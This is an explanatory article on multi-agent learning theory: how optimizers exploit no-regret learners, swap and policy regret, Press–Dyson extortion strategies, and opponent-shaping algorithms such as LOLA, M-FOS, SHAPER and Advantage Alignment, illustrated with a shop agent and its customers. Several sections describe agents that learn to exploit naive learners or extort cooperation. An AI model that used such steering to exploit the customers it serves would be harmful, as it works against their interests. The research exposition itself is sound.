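The optimizer gets a positive payoff only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. If the optimizer commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Mid, and the optimizer loses 2 per round. If it plays Bottom at most half the time, it earns at most 0 on average when the learner replies with Right, and always 0 when the learner replies with Left. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

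Now suppose they play 1,000 rounds, and the learner always plays the action that would have earned the most so far. The optimizer plays Top for the first 500 rounds and Bottom for the last 500.

During the first 500 rounds the learner plays Left, which gains 0.1 per round. (The options are tied in the opening round, and the learner is assumed to choose Left.) By round 500, Left would have earned 50, Mid −500 and Right 0. The optimizer has earned nothing.

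After the switch to Bottom, Left loses 1 point per round and Mid gains 1, but the learner still chooses the action with the highest total. Left stays ahead for another 50 rounds, until its total falls to 0. Right then leads for the remaining 450 rounds, because Mid's total was -500 at the switch and reaches 0 only at the end. The optimizer earns 2 points in each of these 450 rounds, 900 in all.

The learner has earned 500 × 0.1 − 50 × 1 + 450 × 0 = 0. In hindsight, always playing Left would have earned −450, and always playing Mid or always playing Right would have earned 0. The learner's regret is therefore zero, although the optimizer earned 900 points in a game worth 0 to it. Swap regret does reflect the learner's mistake. The optimizer played Bottom in all 450 rounds in which the learner played Right, so playing Mid in those rounds would have earned the learner 1 more each time, for a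 swap regret of 450.

A learner with a swap-regret guarantee couldn't have kept playing Right for so long. The optimizer would have to play Top in about half of those rounds to keep such a learner on Right, and the payoffs of −2 would cancel the payoffs of +2.

The learner's rule, follow-the-leader, is not a no-regret algorithm, since an opponent who can predict it can win every round of matching pennies. But several popular no-regret algorithms behave much like it, including multiplicative weights, which gives more probability to actions with higher totals. Deng and colleagues call an algorithm "mean-based" if it almost never plays an action whose total is well behind the best. The same plan works against all mean-based algorithms, and the optimizer doesn't have to watch what the learner does. As the small payoff shrinks towards zero, the optimizer's gain approaches 1 point per round.

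The optimizer needs to know roughly when the game will end so that it can switch from Top to Bottom halfway through. If the game continued after round 1,000 and the optimizer kept playing Bottom, the learner would switch to Mid and the optimizer would lose 2 points a round. To exploit the learner again, it would first have to play Top for 4,500 rounds until Left caught up, losing 2 points in each, and the following run of Bottom would only win those points back. The optimizer could keep its 900 points by playing Top slightly more than half the time, but its average per round would fall as the game went on.

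The optimizer also has to be right about the learner's rule. Suppose the learner counts only the last 100 rounds. After the optimizer switches to Bottom, the learner gives up Left within 10 rounds, plays Right for 40, and then plays Mid for the remaining 450. The optimizer wins 80 points and loses 900, so it finishes at −820 with a plan that should have earned it 900.

Finding the best plan is hard even against a known mean-based learner. The learner's state is a list of each action's total payoff so far, and the optimizer must plan how to influence those totals. Deng and colleagues leave open whether the best plan can be computed in general.

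### The price of protection

Low swap regret is both necessary and sufficient for full protection. Mansour and colleagues proved that if an algorithm has swap regret R on some sequence of payoffs, there is a game in which an optimizer can earn R/2 more in total than its Stackelberg value allows. They build the game around that algorithm's weakness, and it gives the optimizer 2^k actions when the learner has k. A learner without a guarantee of low swap regret is therefore exploitable in some game, though that game may be very different from the one it actually plays.

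A guarantee of low swap regret takes longer to become useful than one of low ordinary regret. Over n rounds with k actions, known algorithms keep swap regret to the order of √(nk log k), which is √k times the bound for ordinary regret. With 100 actions, the bound is ten times as large, and it takes 100 times as many rounds to bring average regret down to the same level. A shop agent that replies in free text has far more than 100 possible actions, so its developer would first have to group the replies into a few kinds.

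Private information makes it even harder to protect a learner. In a Bayesian game, the learner has a "type" that the optimizer can't see, such as how much a buyer values an item. The natural defense, running a separate low-swap-regret algorithm for each type, can fail. Mansour and colleagues give a simple game in which an optimizer beats such a learner by a fixed amount per round. They define a stronger measure, polytope swap regret, and prove that keeping it low is enough to protect the learner. They conjecture, but do not prove, that this is also necessary. The running time of their algorithm depends on the number of ways to assign an action to each type, which is already 59,049 for three actions and ten types.

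### Finding out what the learner wants

The shop could work out its 50% rate of checks only because it knew what customers gain and lose by exaggerating. An optimizer would usually have to learn this from how the other side plays. In *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) proved that it can't always do so if it knows only that the learner has no regret. They constructed two games with the same payoffs for the optimizer but different payoffs for the learner. For any method the optimizer uses, there is a no-regret algorithm the learner can use that keeps the optimizer's payoff a fixed amount per round below the Stackelberg value in one of the two games. An optimizer that knew which game it was in could reach the Stackelberg value in either.

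The optimizer only needs to know approximately which of its own mixes lead to which best reply, not the learner's exact payoffs. It can then choose a mix slightly inside the region that leads to the reply it wants, as the shop did by checking 55% of claims. If the learner's regret over n rounds grows like √n, the optimizer's total shortfall from the Stackelberg value grows like n^(3/4). Halving the average shortfall then takes 16 times as many rounds, and Zhang and colleagues show that no method can do substantially better against every such learner.

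The way a learner updates its behaviour can reveal its payoffs. In one of two examples from Zhang and colleagues, a learner with two actions always shifts towards the action that would have done better against the optimizer's last mix of actions. A shop facing such customers could try one rate of checks, see whether exaggeration rises or falls, and use the result to halve the range of rates left to search. After ten trials, the shop would know, to within about a tenth of a percentage point, the rate of checks above which exaggeration falls.

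In the other example, the optimizer knows the exact formula by which the learner shifts probability towards better-paying actions. Suppose each round multiplies the customer's odds of exaggerating by e^(0.01d), where d is the number of extra dollars that exaggerating would have earned. If a round without checks raises the odds by about 10.5%, the shop can infer that exaggerating would have earned $10 more. Because the updates contain random noise, the shop has to repeat the measurement and average the results.

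Both methods assume that the optimizer can see the learner's probabilities. A real shop sees only individual claims, so it would have to estimate the probabilities from many customers, who may not all learn in the same way.

Having several learners also weakens the original guarantee, because they respond to each other as well as to the optimizer. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) gives an example with two learners who each choose between two conventions and earn 1 if they agree. The optimizer earns 1 if they agree on the second convention and 0 if they agree on the first. It has only one action, so it can't influence them. If the learners start on the first convention, neither has any regret about staying there, and the optimizer gets 0 forever. Its Stackelberg value is 1 if we assume the learners settle on the equilibrium that is best for it.

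The result still fails if we assume the worst equilibrium instead. In D'Andrea's other example, every Nash equilibrium between the learners gives the optimizer a payoff of 0. But two no-regret learners can cycle through three outcomes, two in which they agree and one in which they disagree and the optimizer loses, giving the optimizer an average payoff of −1/3.

D'Andrea proves that the optimizer can still secure a "correlated Stackelberg value", which is calculated by assuming that the learners reach the correlated equilibrium that is worst for the optimizer. The result requires the learners to satisfy a slightly stricter condition than no regret, under which they wouldn't gain by replacing any one of their actions with another. This lower value is the relevant one for a shop whose customers exchange information.

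### Policy regret

Regret and swap regret both take the other side's moves as given. This makes sense against a fixed or drifting counterparty, but an adaptive one would have moved differently if the player had. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, constant defection earns 14 and constant cooperation earns 30. Yet the defector has no regret. Tit-for-tat cooperated once and then defected nine times, and against those ten moves constant cooperation would have earned only 3.

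Policy regret is what the best fixed policy would have earned, given how the other side would have reacted to it, minus what the player actually earned. In the example it is 30 − 14 = 16. Arora and colleagues studied policy regret for repeated choices between actions. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) extends it to Markov games made up of many episodes, each of which could be one conversation with a customer. In every episode, the opponent chooses its policy based on the learner's policies so far, including the current one.

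They first prove that no learner can keep policy regret low against every such opponent. The learner knows nothing about the opponent before the first episode, so its choice of opening policy depends only on its own algorithm. Suppose the opponent responds only to what happens in the first episode. If the learner opens with the policy it was most likely to choose, the opponent keeps rewards low forever. Otherwise, it allows high rewards. If the difference is 1 point per episode, a learner that made the wrong choice has a policy regret of about 1,000 after 1,000 episodes, and nothing it did after the first episode could have reduced it.

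Randomizing the first choice only partly helps. A learner that picks among ten opening policies with equal probability still falls into the trap 10% of the time, so its expected policy regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes, reaching about 100 after 1,000. Its ordinary regret stays at zero because that measure compares policies only against the opponent that the learner has already made unfriendly.

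Under this result, every learner has at least one such opponent, but these opponents aren't necessarily common. A customer who leaves for good after a rude first reply is close to being one, but most customers give a shop more than one chance.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora then ask which conditions on the opponent make learning possible. Limiting its memory isn't enough, because if its way of responding can change arbitrarily between episodes, learning may still take a number of episodes that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Even an opponent with a short memory and an unchanging rule can be too hard to learn against, because the learner may be unable to infer anything about its response to one policy from its response to another. In their example, only one secret policy earns a reward, so the learner has to try policies one by one. With ten states, two actions and five steps per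 episode, there are 2^50 deterministic policies, about 10^15.

Learning becomes feasible if the opponent is also "consistent", meaning that its behaviour in a given state and step depends only on what the learner's recent policies prescribe there. In the same example, if the opponent responds only to the current policy, the learner needs to find out just 5 × 10 × 2 = 100 responses. The policy regret of Nguyen-Tang and Arora's algorithm grows as the square root of the number of episodes.

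If the opponent remembers earlier policies too, the learner should change policy rarely and wait before recording results. For example, if customers react to this week's rules and those of the previous three weeks, a shop should keep new rules in place for three weeks before collecting data. The shop needs to know at least an upper limit on how long customers remember.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora argue that we can expect self-interested opponents to be consistent. This is doubtful, because a best response in one state often depends on what will happen later. For example, a customer's opening demand depends on how the agent will react to a second complaint, so the demand can change even if the agent's policy for the opening hasn't. Nguyen-Tang and Arora also acknowledge that their algorithms are computationally inefficient, because they search through the learner's whole set of policies.

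If the opponent plays its best response to each policy, the fixed policy that does best after accounting for those responses is the one that earns the Stackelberg value. An agent that minimizes policy regret against such an opponent is therefore learning to be a good optimizer.

### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

The optimizer in the three-action game profited by changing its behaviour halfway, but in the repeated prisoner's dilemma a player can exploit a learner while following one fixed rule. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found strategies that fix the ratio between the two players' gains, whatever the other player does.

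These strategies look only at the previous round. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, one of Press and Dyson's examples cooperates with the following probabilities:

| Previous round | Probability of cooperating |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| It cooperated, the opponent defected | 1/2 |
| It defected, the opponent cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

A player's surplus is the amount by which its average payoff exceeds 1, the payoff each player gets when both always defect. A player using this strategy ensures that its surplus is three times its opponent's.

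Press and Dyson prove this with determinants, but a shorter argument also works. In a long game, the extortioner must switch from cooperating to defecting about as often as it switches back, so the change in its probability of cooperating averages zero. After mutual cooperation the probability changes from 1 to 11/13, a change of −4/26. After the other outcomes in the table the changes are −13/26, +7/26 and 0. The extortioner's surplus minus three times the opponent's is −4, −13, +7 and 0 in the same four outcomes, which is 26 times the change in each case. Since the changes average zero, so does this difference, which means the extortioner's average surplus must be three times the opponent's.

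The opponent still decides how large both surpluses are:

| Opponent | Extortioner's average | Opponent's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cooperates at random half the time | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 |

The last row matches the scores that Press and Dyson report. Against a constant cooperator, the extortioner cooperates in 7/11 of the rounds, so it averages 7/11 × 3 + 4/11 × 5 = 41/11, and the cooperator averages 7/11 × 3 = 21/11. The opponent does best by cooperating every time, even though both would have earned 3 in a fair arrangement. A greedier extortioner gets a larger share but gives the opponent less incentive to cooperate. As the ratio rises without limit, the extortioner's average approaches 4.33 and the opponent's falls toward 1. If the ratio is 1, tit-for-tat is one of the possible strategies.

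Extortion works on what Press and Dyson call an "evolutionary" player, which is essentially a naive learner. In numerical experiments, they let this player improve by small steps against an extortioner who demanded a ratio of 5. In every run the learner ended up cooperating fully, scoring about 1.59 points per round against the extortioner's 3.94. They didn't prove that this always happens. Remembering more rounds doesn't help the learner, because for any strategy with a longer memory there is a one-round strategy that gives the same average scores against the extortioner.

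A player with a theory of mind can refuse to be extorted by defecting, which hurts both sides, in the hope that the extortioner will settle for less. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Refusing is pointless if the extortioner never changes its strategy, so an extortioner has an advantage if it can convince the other player that it won't. A program that its owner can't easily alter may be more convincing than a person. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that extortionate programs outscored generous ones in laboratory experiments when games were long and people knew they faced a computer.

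Two extortioners do badly against each other. If each enforces a surplus three times the other's, both surpluses must be zero. *Outlearning extortioners* instead considers opponents with "unbending" strategies, which can lead to fairer play.

*Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* presents extortion as a result about the infinitely repeated game. In a finite game, the ratio holds only approximately. With the strategy above, the extortioner's expected total surplus can differ from three times the opponent's by up to 26 points, because the extortioner's probability of cooperating can change by at most 1 between the start and the end. That difference is a negligible 0.026 points per round over 1,000 rounds, but over ten rounds it is 2.6 points per round, which makes the guarantee almost meaningless.

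*Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that the exact ratio also depends on the exact probabilities. The incentive to cooperate can still survive some errors. Suppose the extortioner mistakenly cooperates 5% of the time after mutual defection. A constant defector then averages 1.36 and the extortioner only 0.91, so extortion fails against this opponent. But constant cooperation still earns the opponent 1.91, so a learner that compares the two payoffs will still cooperate.

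A mistake about the opponent's payoffs can be worse. Suppose the opponent's payoff when cheated is −3 instead of 0, perhaps because it resents unfair treatment. Constant cooperation then earns it 7/11 × 3 − 4/11 × 3 = 0.82 per round, less than the 1 it gets by always defecting. The opponent may therefore always defect, leaving the extortioner with 1 per round instead of the 3.73 it expected.

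## Algorithms that steer how others learn

The optimizers in the previous section profited because a theorist had worked out a plan for them. In opponent shaping, a program (the shaping agent) learns to find such plans itself. "Opponent" here means any other agent, including a possible partner.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) divides the methods into two groups. Methods in the first group include the other agent's learning step in the shaping agent's learning rule. Those in the second let the shaping agent play against learners many times, so that it discovers how its actions affect what they learn. Nearly all the evidence comes from small games in which the researchers chose both players.

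### The LOLA update

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, started this line of work with an algorithm called LOLA. Let θ₁ be the numbers that set agent 1's policy, such as its probabilities of cooperating, and θ₂ the same for agent 2. Agent 1's expected total reward is V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A naive learner takes a step of size δ up the slope of its own reward:

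θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

where ∇₁ is the slope with respect to θ₁. LOLA assumes that agent 2 learns in this way too, with step size η, so agent 2's next change will be

Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂).

LOLA then maximizes the reward that agent 1 will get after that change, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). If the change is small, a first-order (straight-line) approximation is good enough:

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂).

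The last term is what agent 1 gains or loses from agent 2's next learning step. Agent 1 can influence it, because Δθ₂ depends on the slope that agent 2 faces, and that slope depends on how agent 1 plays. Taking the slope of the whole expression with respect to θ₁ gives the LOLA update:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁) · (∇₁∇₂V₂).

The extra term multiplies two quantities. ∇₂V₁ is how much agent 1 gains when agent 2's policy changes, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ is how a change in agent 1's policy alters what agent 2 learns. The term therefore moves agent 1 towards policies from which agent 2 will learn something that benefits agent 1. (Strictly, ∇₂V₁ depends on θ₁ as well. Foerster and colleagues ignore this in order to concentrate on shaping.)

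Matching pennies shows the effect of the extra term. In the earlier example, V₁ = 4ab and V₂ = −4ab, where a and b are the players' distances from showing heads half the time. Player 1's extra term is 4a × (−4) = −16a, multiplied by the two step sizes. With both step sizes at 0.05, the updates become

a′ = 0.96a + 0.2b

b′ = 0.96b − 0.2a

and the squared distance from equilibrium is 0.9616 times what it was. It shrinks by almost 4% at every step, whereas with naive learners it grew by 4%. Foerster and colleagues saw the same contrast in repeated matching pennies, where agents could also react to the previous round. By their measure, pairs of LOLA agents played the equilibrium 98.8% of the time at the end of training, and pairs of naive learners never did.

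### How the extra term can lead to tit-for-tat

In a simplified version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the shop agent settles promptly with probability p if the buyer's last report was honest and with probability q if it was exaggerated. The buyer is honest half the time, whatever happened before. The payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and p and q both start at 50%.

Because the agent treats both kinds of report the same way, the buyer loses 0.015 points per round for each extra percentage point of honesty. A naive buyer will therefore learn to exaggerate more. The agent, however, would gain 0.035 points per round from the same increase in honesty.

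A naive agent takes no account of what the buyer will learn. Settling promptly lowers its own payoff whatever the buyer does, so it reduces p and q at the same rate. LOLA's extra term adds the effect on the buyer's learning. Raising p makes honesty more rewarding for the buyer, because honest reports then earn better treatment in the next round. Raising q makes honesty less rewarding, because exaggerated reports earn better treatment too. In this example, the buyer's slope rises by 3 for each unit of p and falls by 4 for each unit of q. Multiplying by the agent's stake in the buyer's honesty, 3.5 per unit, gives 10.5 and −14. With η = 0.1, the agent's update is made up as follows:

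| | Naive slope | Extra term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| p (after an honest report) | −0.75 | +1.05 | +0.30 |
| q (after an exaggerated report) | −0.75 | −1.40 | −2.15 |

The agent now settles more promptly with a buyer who has just been honest, and much less promptly with one who hasn't. If p reaches 1 and q reaches 0, the agent is playing tit-for-tat. A buyer who is honest half the time then gains 0.02 points per round from each extra percentage point of honesty, so a naive buyer will learn to be honest, even though the agent has maximized only its own reward throughout.

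The result depends on how fast the agent assumes the buyer learns. If this rate, η, is below about 0.07, the extra term is too small and p falls too. LOLA's user has to set η, and a shop has no obvious way to find out how fast its customers learn.

Foerster and colleagues gave each agent five adjustable probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Each agent scored −1 per round when both cooperated and −2 when both defected. After training, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round and pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06. Play matched tit-for-tat 21% of the time for the naive pairs and 81% of the time for the LOLA pairs. The LOLA figure fell to 66% when the agents had to estimate the slopes from samples of play.

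They also tested LOLA in the Coin Game, in which a red agent and a blue agent move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. An agent earns a point for any coin it takes, but loses two points when the other agent takes a coin of its colour. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents collected were their own colour, or about 60% when they had to infer each other's policies from observed moves.

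LOLA can also outscore its partner. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it averaged −1.28 against a naive learner, which averaged −1.54. Both scored higher than two naive learners would have against each other.

### When both sides use LOLA

LOLA's prediction is wrong if the other agent is also using LOLA, because that agent won't take a naive step. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, illustrate the harm with a tandem bicycle whose riders face opposite directions. The riders push their pedals with forces x and y, where a negative number means pedalling backwards. Each wants to make a loss as small as possible:

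rider 1's loss = (x + y)² − 2x

rider 2's loss = (x + y)² − 2y

The squared term penalizes them for pushing against each other, but each also prefers to pedal forwards. Naive learners settle where x + y = 1 and their losses add up to zero. A LOLA rider predicts that if it pushes harder, the other will ease off. Both riders therefore push harder, and neither eases off. With a step size of 0.1, they settle where x + y = 4/3, with an average loss of 4/9 each. Letcher and colleagues call this "arrogant" behaviour.

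The simplest remedy is to predict the other agent's next step but treat it as fixed, which removes LOLA's shaping term. Letcher and colleagues call this variant LookAhead. It settles at the right point in the tandem game and has a general stability guarantee. However, LookAhead agents mostly defect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because they lack the shaping term that moved LOLA towards tit-for-tat.

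Stable opponent shaping takes the LookAhead step plus a fraction of the shaping term, and recalculates the fraction at every step by two rules. First, the shaping term must never reverse the LookAhead step. Where the LOLA riders got stuck, the shaping term cancelled the LookAhead step. At a typical setting, stable opponent shaping uses only half the shaping term there, so the riders keep moving towards x + y = 1. Second, the fraction shrinks towards zero as the agents' slopes flatten out, so shaping fades once play is about to settle.

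Letcher and colleagues proved that agents using stable opponent shaping converge to a stable fixed point if they start close to it and take small enough steps. A stable fixed point is roughly the equivalent, for several learners, of a local minimum of the loss for one. LOLA has no such guarantee. In their experiments, stable opponent shaping reached an average loss of zero in the tandem game and played tit-for-tat about as often as LOLA in the prisoner's dilemma. It limits the harm from LOLA's wrong prediction, but it still treats the other agent as a naive learner.

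An agent could instead assume that the other agent uses LOLA. But that assumption would be wrong if the other agent made it too, and each further level of such reasoning would have the same problem. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) shows that adding levels can even increase the inconsistency between what agents assume about each other and how they actually learn. In the tandem game with a step size of 1, the paper's measure of inconsistency was 128 for ordinary LOLA and 131,072 for the sixth-level version.

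COLA (consistent LOLA) looks directly for a pair of update rules that predict each other correctly. If f₁ and f₂ are the two agents' updates and α is the step size, they must satisfy

f₁ = α ∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂)

f₂ = α ∇₂V₂(θ₁ + f₁, θ₂)

for every pair of policies. Each update is then the right one given the update that the other agent actually makes. COLA represents f₁ and f₂ as neural networks and trains them until the two sides of each equation nearly match. The agents then use the trained networks to update their policies.

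Willi and colleagues proved that consistent rules can drift away from stable fixed points, as LOLA does. Researchers had suspected that LOLA does this because it is inconsistent. In the tandem game with a step size of 0.1, for example, consistent rules settle at x + y ≈ 1.17, which is closer to 1 than LOLA's result but still above 1. However, COLA converges over a wider range of step sizes than LOLA.

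In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two COLA agents earned close to the highest possible joint payoff without learning tit-for-tat. Their joint payoff doesn't show how either would fare against a defector. To train COLA's networks, a developer needs the other agent's payoffs and policy parameters.

### Looking beyond the next step

LOLA considers only the other agent's next learning step. In the three-action game of the previous section, the optimizer earned nothing for 500 rounds before it could profit from what the learner had learned. An agent that looks one step ahead has little reason to start such a plan.

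LOLA also needs the second derivatives ∇₁∇₂V₂, which have one entry for every pairing of a parameter from one agent with a parameter from the other. That is 25 entries for two agents with five parameters each, and a trillion for two networks with a million each. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* that computing these derivatives makes LOLA impractical for language models.

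Chris Lu and others proposed model-free opponent shaping (M-FOS) in 2022 to deal with both problems. M-FOS treats the other agent's whole course of learning as a game in its own right, called the meta-game. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, describe its parts as follows. The state consists of both agents' current policies. The shaping agent's action is to choose its own next policy. The two policies then play an episode of the ordinary game, and the shaping agent's total reward in that episode is its reward for the move. The other agent learns from the episode, which leads to the next state. Over M episodes, the shaping agent maximizes the expected value of

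J(policies in episode 1) + J(policies in episode 2) + … + J(policies in episode M)

where J is its reward from one episode. It can therefore accept a loss in early episodes if the other agent then learns something that pays off later.

The other agent's learning rule doesn't change, so the next state depends only on the current policies, the shaping agent's choice and chance. This makes the meta-game a single-agent problem, just as including the last move in the state did for playing against tit-for-tat. Ordinary reinforcement learning can solve it by trial and error, without using second derivatives or knowing the other agent's learning rule.

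This approach requires a very large amount of practice against learners that start afresh each time. To compare several shaping methods in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) had to retrain M-FOS. For games with only two actions, they used 1,024 updates, each based on 4,096 simulated lifetimes of a learner, or about 4.2 million lifetimes in all. A shop would have to run this training on simulated customers, and what the agent learned would be useful only if real customers learned in a similar way.

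An agent that optimizes over a longer horizon can gain more at a naive learner's expense. Lee and colleagues tested M-FOS against a naive learner in a prisoner's dilemma where each player scores −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. M-FOS averaged about −0.48 per round, while the naive learner averaged about −2.17, less than it would have scored if both had always defected.

### One agent instead of two

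In M-FOS, an inner agent plays the ordinary game, and an outer agent adjusts the inner agent between episodes. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the outer agent only has to output five probabilities. An inner agent that is a large neural network is much harder to control.

SHAPER, a later method by Akbir Khan and others, replaces the pair with a single recurrent neural network, which carries an internal memory from one step to the next. According to *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, SHAPER's key idea is to distinguish history, which is what has happened in the current episode, from context, which is what the agent has carried over from earlier episodes.

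Suppose each episode is one conversation between the shop agent and the buyer. If the buyer has just exaggerated a claim, that is part of the history. The context might include that the buyer's claims have become more honest over the past ten conversations. An agent that sees only the history must respond to the exaggeration in the same way whether the buyer is becoming more or less honest. SHAPER keeps its memory between episodes, so it can respond differently in the two cases. It needs no outer agent because one network handles both history and context.

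SHAPER learns by an evolution strategy, which makes many slightly altered copies of the network, scores them over whole lifetimes, and shifts the weights towards the copies that scored best. This avoids derivatives but is wasteful, since each lifetime of play yields only one score. Lee and colleagues trained SHAPER for 1,000 generations with 1,000 copies in each, and every copy faced ten opponents, for a total of ten million lifetimes.

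### Learning-aware policy gradients

Meulemans and colleagues also use a single network with a long memory, but they train it with a policy gradient, a standard method that makes each action more or less likely according to the reward that followed it. Their method, COALA-PG (co-agent learning-aware policy gradients), needs only first derivatives of the shaping agent's own policy, because the shaping agent observes what the other agent learned instead of calculating it.

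Giving each action the right amount of credit is difficult. Most reinforcement learners play a batch of games before they update, because one game is too noisy to learn from. An action in one game therefore has a small effect on the learner's update, but the update then changes how the learner plays in every game.

Suppose the learner plays B games in parallel and updates its policy after each episode. COALA-PG weights an action by

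(R_now + R_later) / B

where R_now is the shaping agent's remaining reward in the current episode of the same game, and R_later is its reward in all later episodes of all B games. The policy gradient is the expected sum, over all actions in all games, of this weight times the slope of the log-probability of the action.

For example, let B be 16. The shop agent loses 2 points in the current episode when it settles a claim promptly, but the buyer's next update then raises the agent's later reward by 0.5 points in each of the 16 games. The action's effect on the weight is (−2 + 16 × 0.5) / 16 = +0.375, so the agent should settle more often. A method that followed each game separately would count −2 + 0.5 = −1.5 and learn to settle less often. Meulemans and colleagues find that both M-FOS and an ordinary policy gradient count the current episode too heavily, so the signal from shaping gets lost.

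They also sum the contributions of the B games instead of averaging them. Each action has only a small effect on a learner that updates on a large batch, so averaging again would make the shaping signal vanish as batches grew.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that their estimate of the gradient is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero. The proof applies to a shaping agent among agents whose learning rules stay fixed, and the shaping agent doesn't need to see their policies or know those rules. If the others are shaping too, the problem is no longer a single-agent one, so they analyse that case separately to explain how cooperation can arise between two agents that each try to exploit the other.

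### Advantage Alignment

In *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) reduce the computation that shaping requires by leaving out the other agent's learning step. They build on *LOQA* (2024), an earlier method that also influenced the other agent through its expected rewards. They assume that the other agent tries to maximize its reward and chooses an action more often when it expects more reward from that action. The shaping agent can then influence the other agent's choices by changing the reward that follows each one.

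The method relies on advantages. An agent's advantage in a round is how much better the actions just taken are for it, counting expected later rewards, than what it could expect in that situation on average. Call the two agents' advantages in round t A₁(t) and A₂(t). An ordinary policy gradient makes agent 1's action more likely if A₁(t) is positive. Advantage Alignment uses this instead:

A*(t) = A₁(t) + βγ × [Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k)] × A₂(t), summed over all earlier rounds k < t.

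Here γ is the discount factor and β sets how strongly the other agent's choices respond to its expected reward. The sum in brackets measures how well agent 1 has been doing, with recent rounds counting most. The last factor indicates whether the current action is good or bad for agent 2.

Suppose β = 1 and γ = 0.9, and agent 1 has just had two good rounds, with advantages of 1 and then 2. The bracket is 0.81 × 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.61, and multiplying by βγ gives about 2.35. Agent 1 considers a concession with an advantage of −0.5 for itself and 1 for agent 2. The adjusted advantage is −0.5 + 2.35 × 1 = 1.85, so the concession becomes more likely. If agent 1 has instead just had two bad rounds, with advantages of −1 and then −2, the adjusted advantage of the same concession is −0.5 − 2.35 × 1 = −2.85, so it becomes less likely.

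The signs are reversed for an action that takes something from agent 2:

| Agent 1's action | After two good rounds | After two bad rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Concede (A₁ = −0.5, A₂ = +1) | +1.85 | −2.85 |
| Take (A₁ = +0.5, A₂ = −1) | −1.85 | +2.85 |

Agent 1 therefore learns to treat agent 2 well after rounds that went well for agent 1, and badly after rounds that went badly. If agent 2's behaviour caused those results, agent 2 learns that behaving well leads to better treatment. But the formula doesn't account for who was responsible, so two rounds that went badly through bad luck would still push agent 1 towards punishing agent 2. Over many games, such errors should largely cancel out.

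Duque and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, LOLA's extra term also consists of products of the two agents' advantages. Their update doesn't need LOLA's second derivatives, and developers can add it to PPO by changing one quantity. When there are more than two agents, *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) adds one such product for each other agent.

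Agents that Duque and colleagues trained in this way played something close to tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the Coin Game, they cooperated with each other and with an agent that always cooperated, and an agent that always defected couldn't exploit them.

The developer has to know the other agent's rewards during training to calculate A₂. Piche and colleagues, who have adapted the method to language models, point out that the finished policy no longer needs those rewards. A shop could train an agent against simulated customers with known rewards and then deploy it with real customers, if the simulated rewards were realistic enough.

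### How the methods compare

The table lists the main differences. Its entries on the information each method requires describe the versions in the original papers, except for M-FOS and SHAPER, where they describe those in the comparison by Lee and colleagues.

| Method | What it must know about the other agent | Main computing cost | How far it looks ahead | Usual behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
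| LOLA | Its payoffs, its learning rule, and its policy or a model of it | Second derivatives, which grow with the square of the number of parameters | One learning step | Cooperates with itself, takes a little more than a naive learner |
| Stable opponent shaping | The same as LOLA | The same as LOLA | One learning step | Much like LOLA, but stops shaping as play settles |
| COLA | Its payoffs and policy parameters | Training two extra networks for each game | One learning step, predicted consistently | High joint payoff without tit-for-tat |
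| M-FOS | Its policy in small games, its rewards in the Coin Game | Millions of simulated lifetimes | A whole lifetime of learning | Exploits naive learners |
| SHAPER | Only what it observes in play | Millions of simulated lifetimes | A whole lifetime of learning | Exploits naive learners |
| COALA-PG | Only what it observes in play | Many batches of simulated lifetimes, first derivatives only | A whole lifetime of learning | Depends on its training partners |
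| Advantage Alignment | Its rewards, during training only | Slightly more than an ordinary policy gradient | Later rounds of the same game | Reciprocates, much like tit-for-tat |

Lee and colleagues ran several of these methods against each other in a tournament. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each pair played 50 matches of 20 rounds and could learn between matches. M-FOS averaged 3.88 per round against a naive learner, which averaged 1.08. SHAPER averaged 3.53 and the naive learner 1.57. A version of LOLA that had to infer the other agent's policy averaged 2.90 to the naive learner's 2.60, which is close to an even split.

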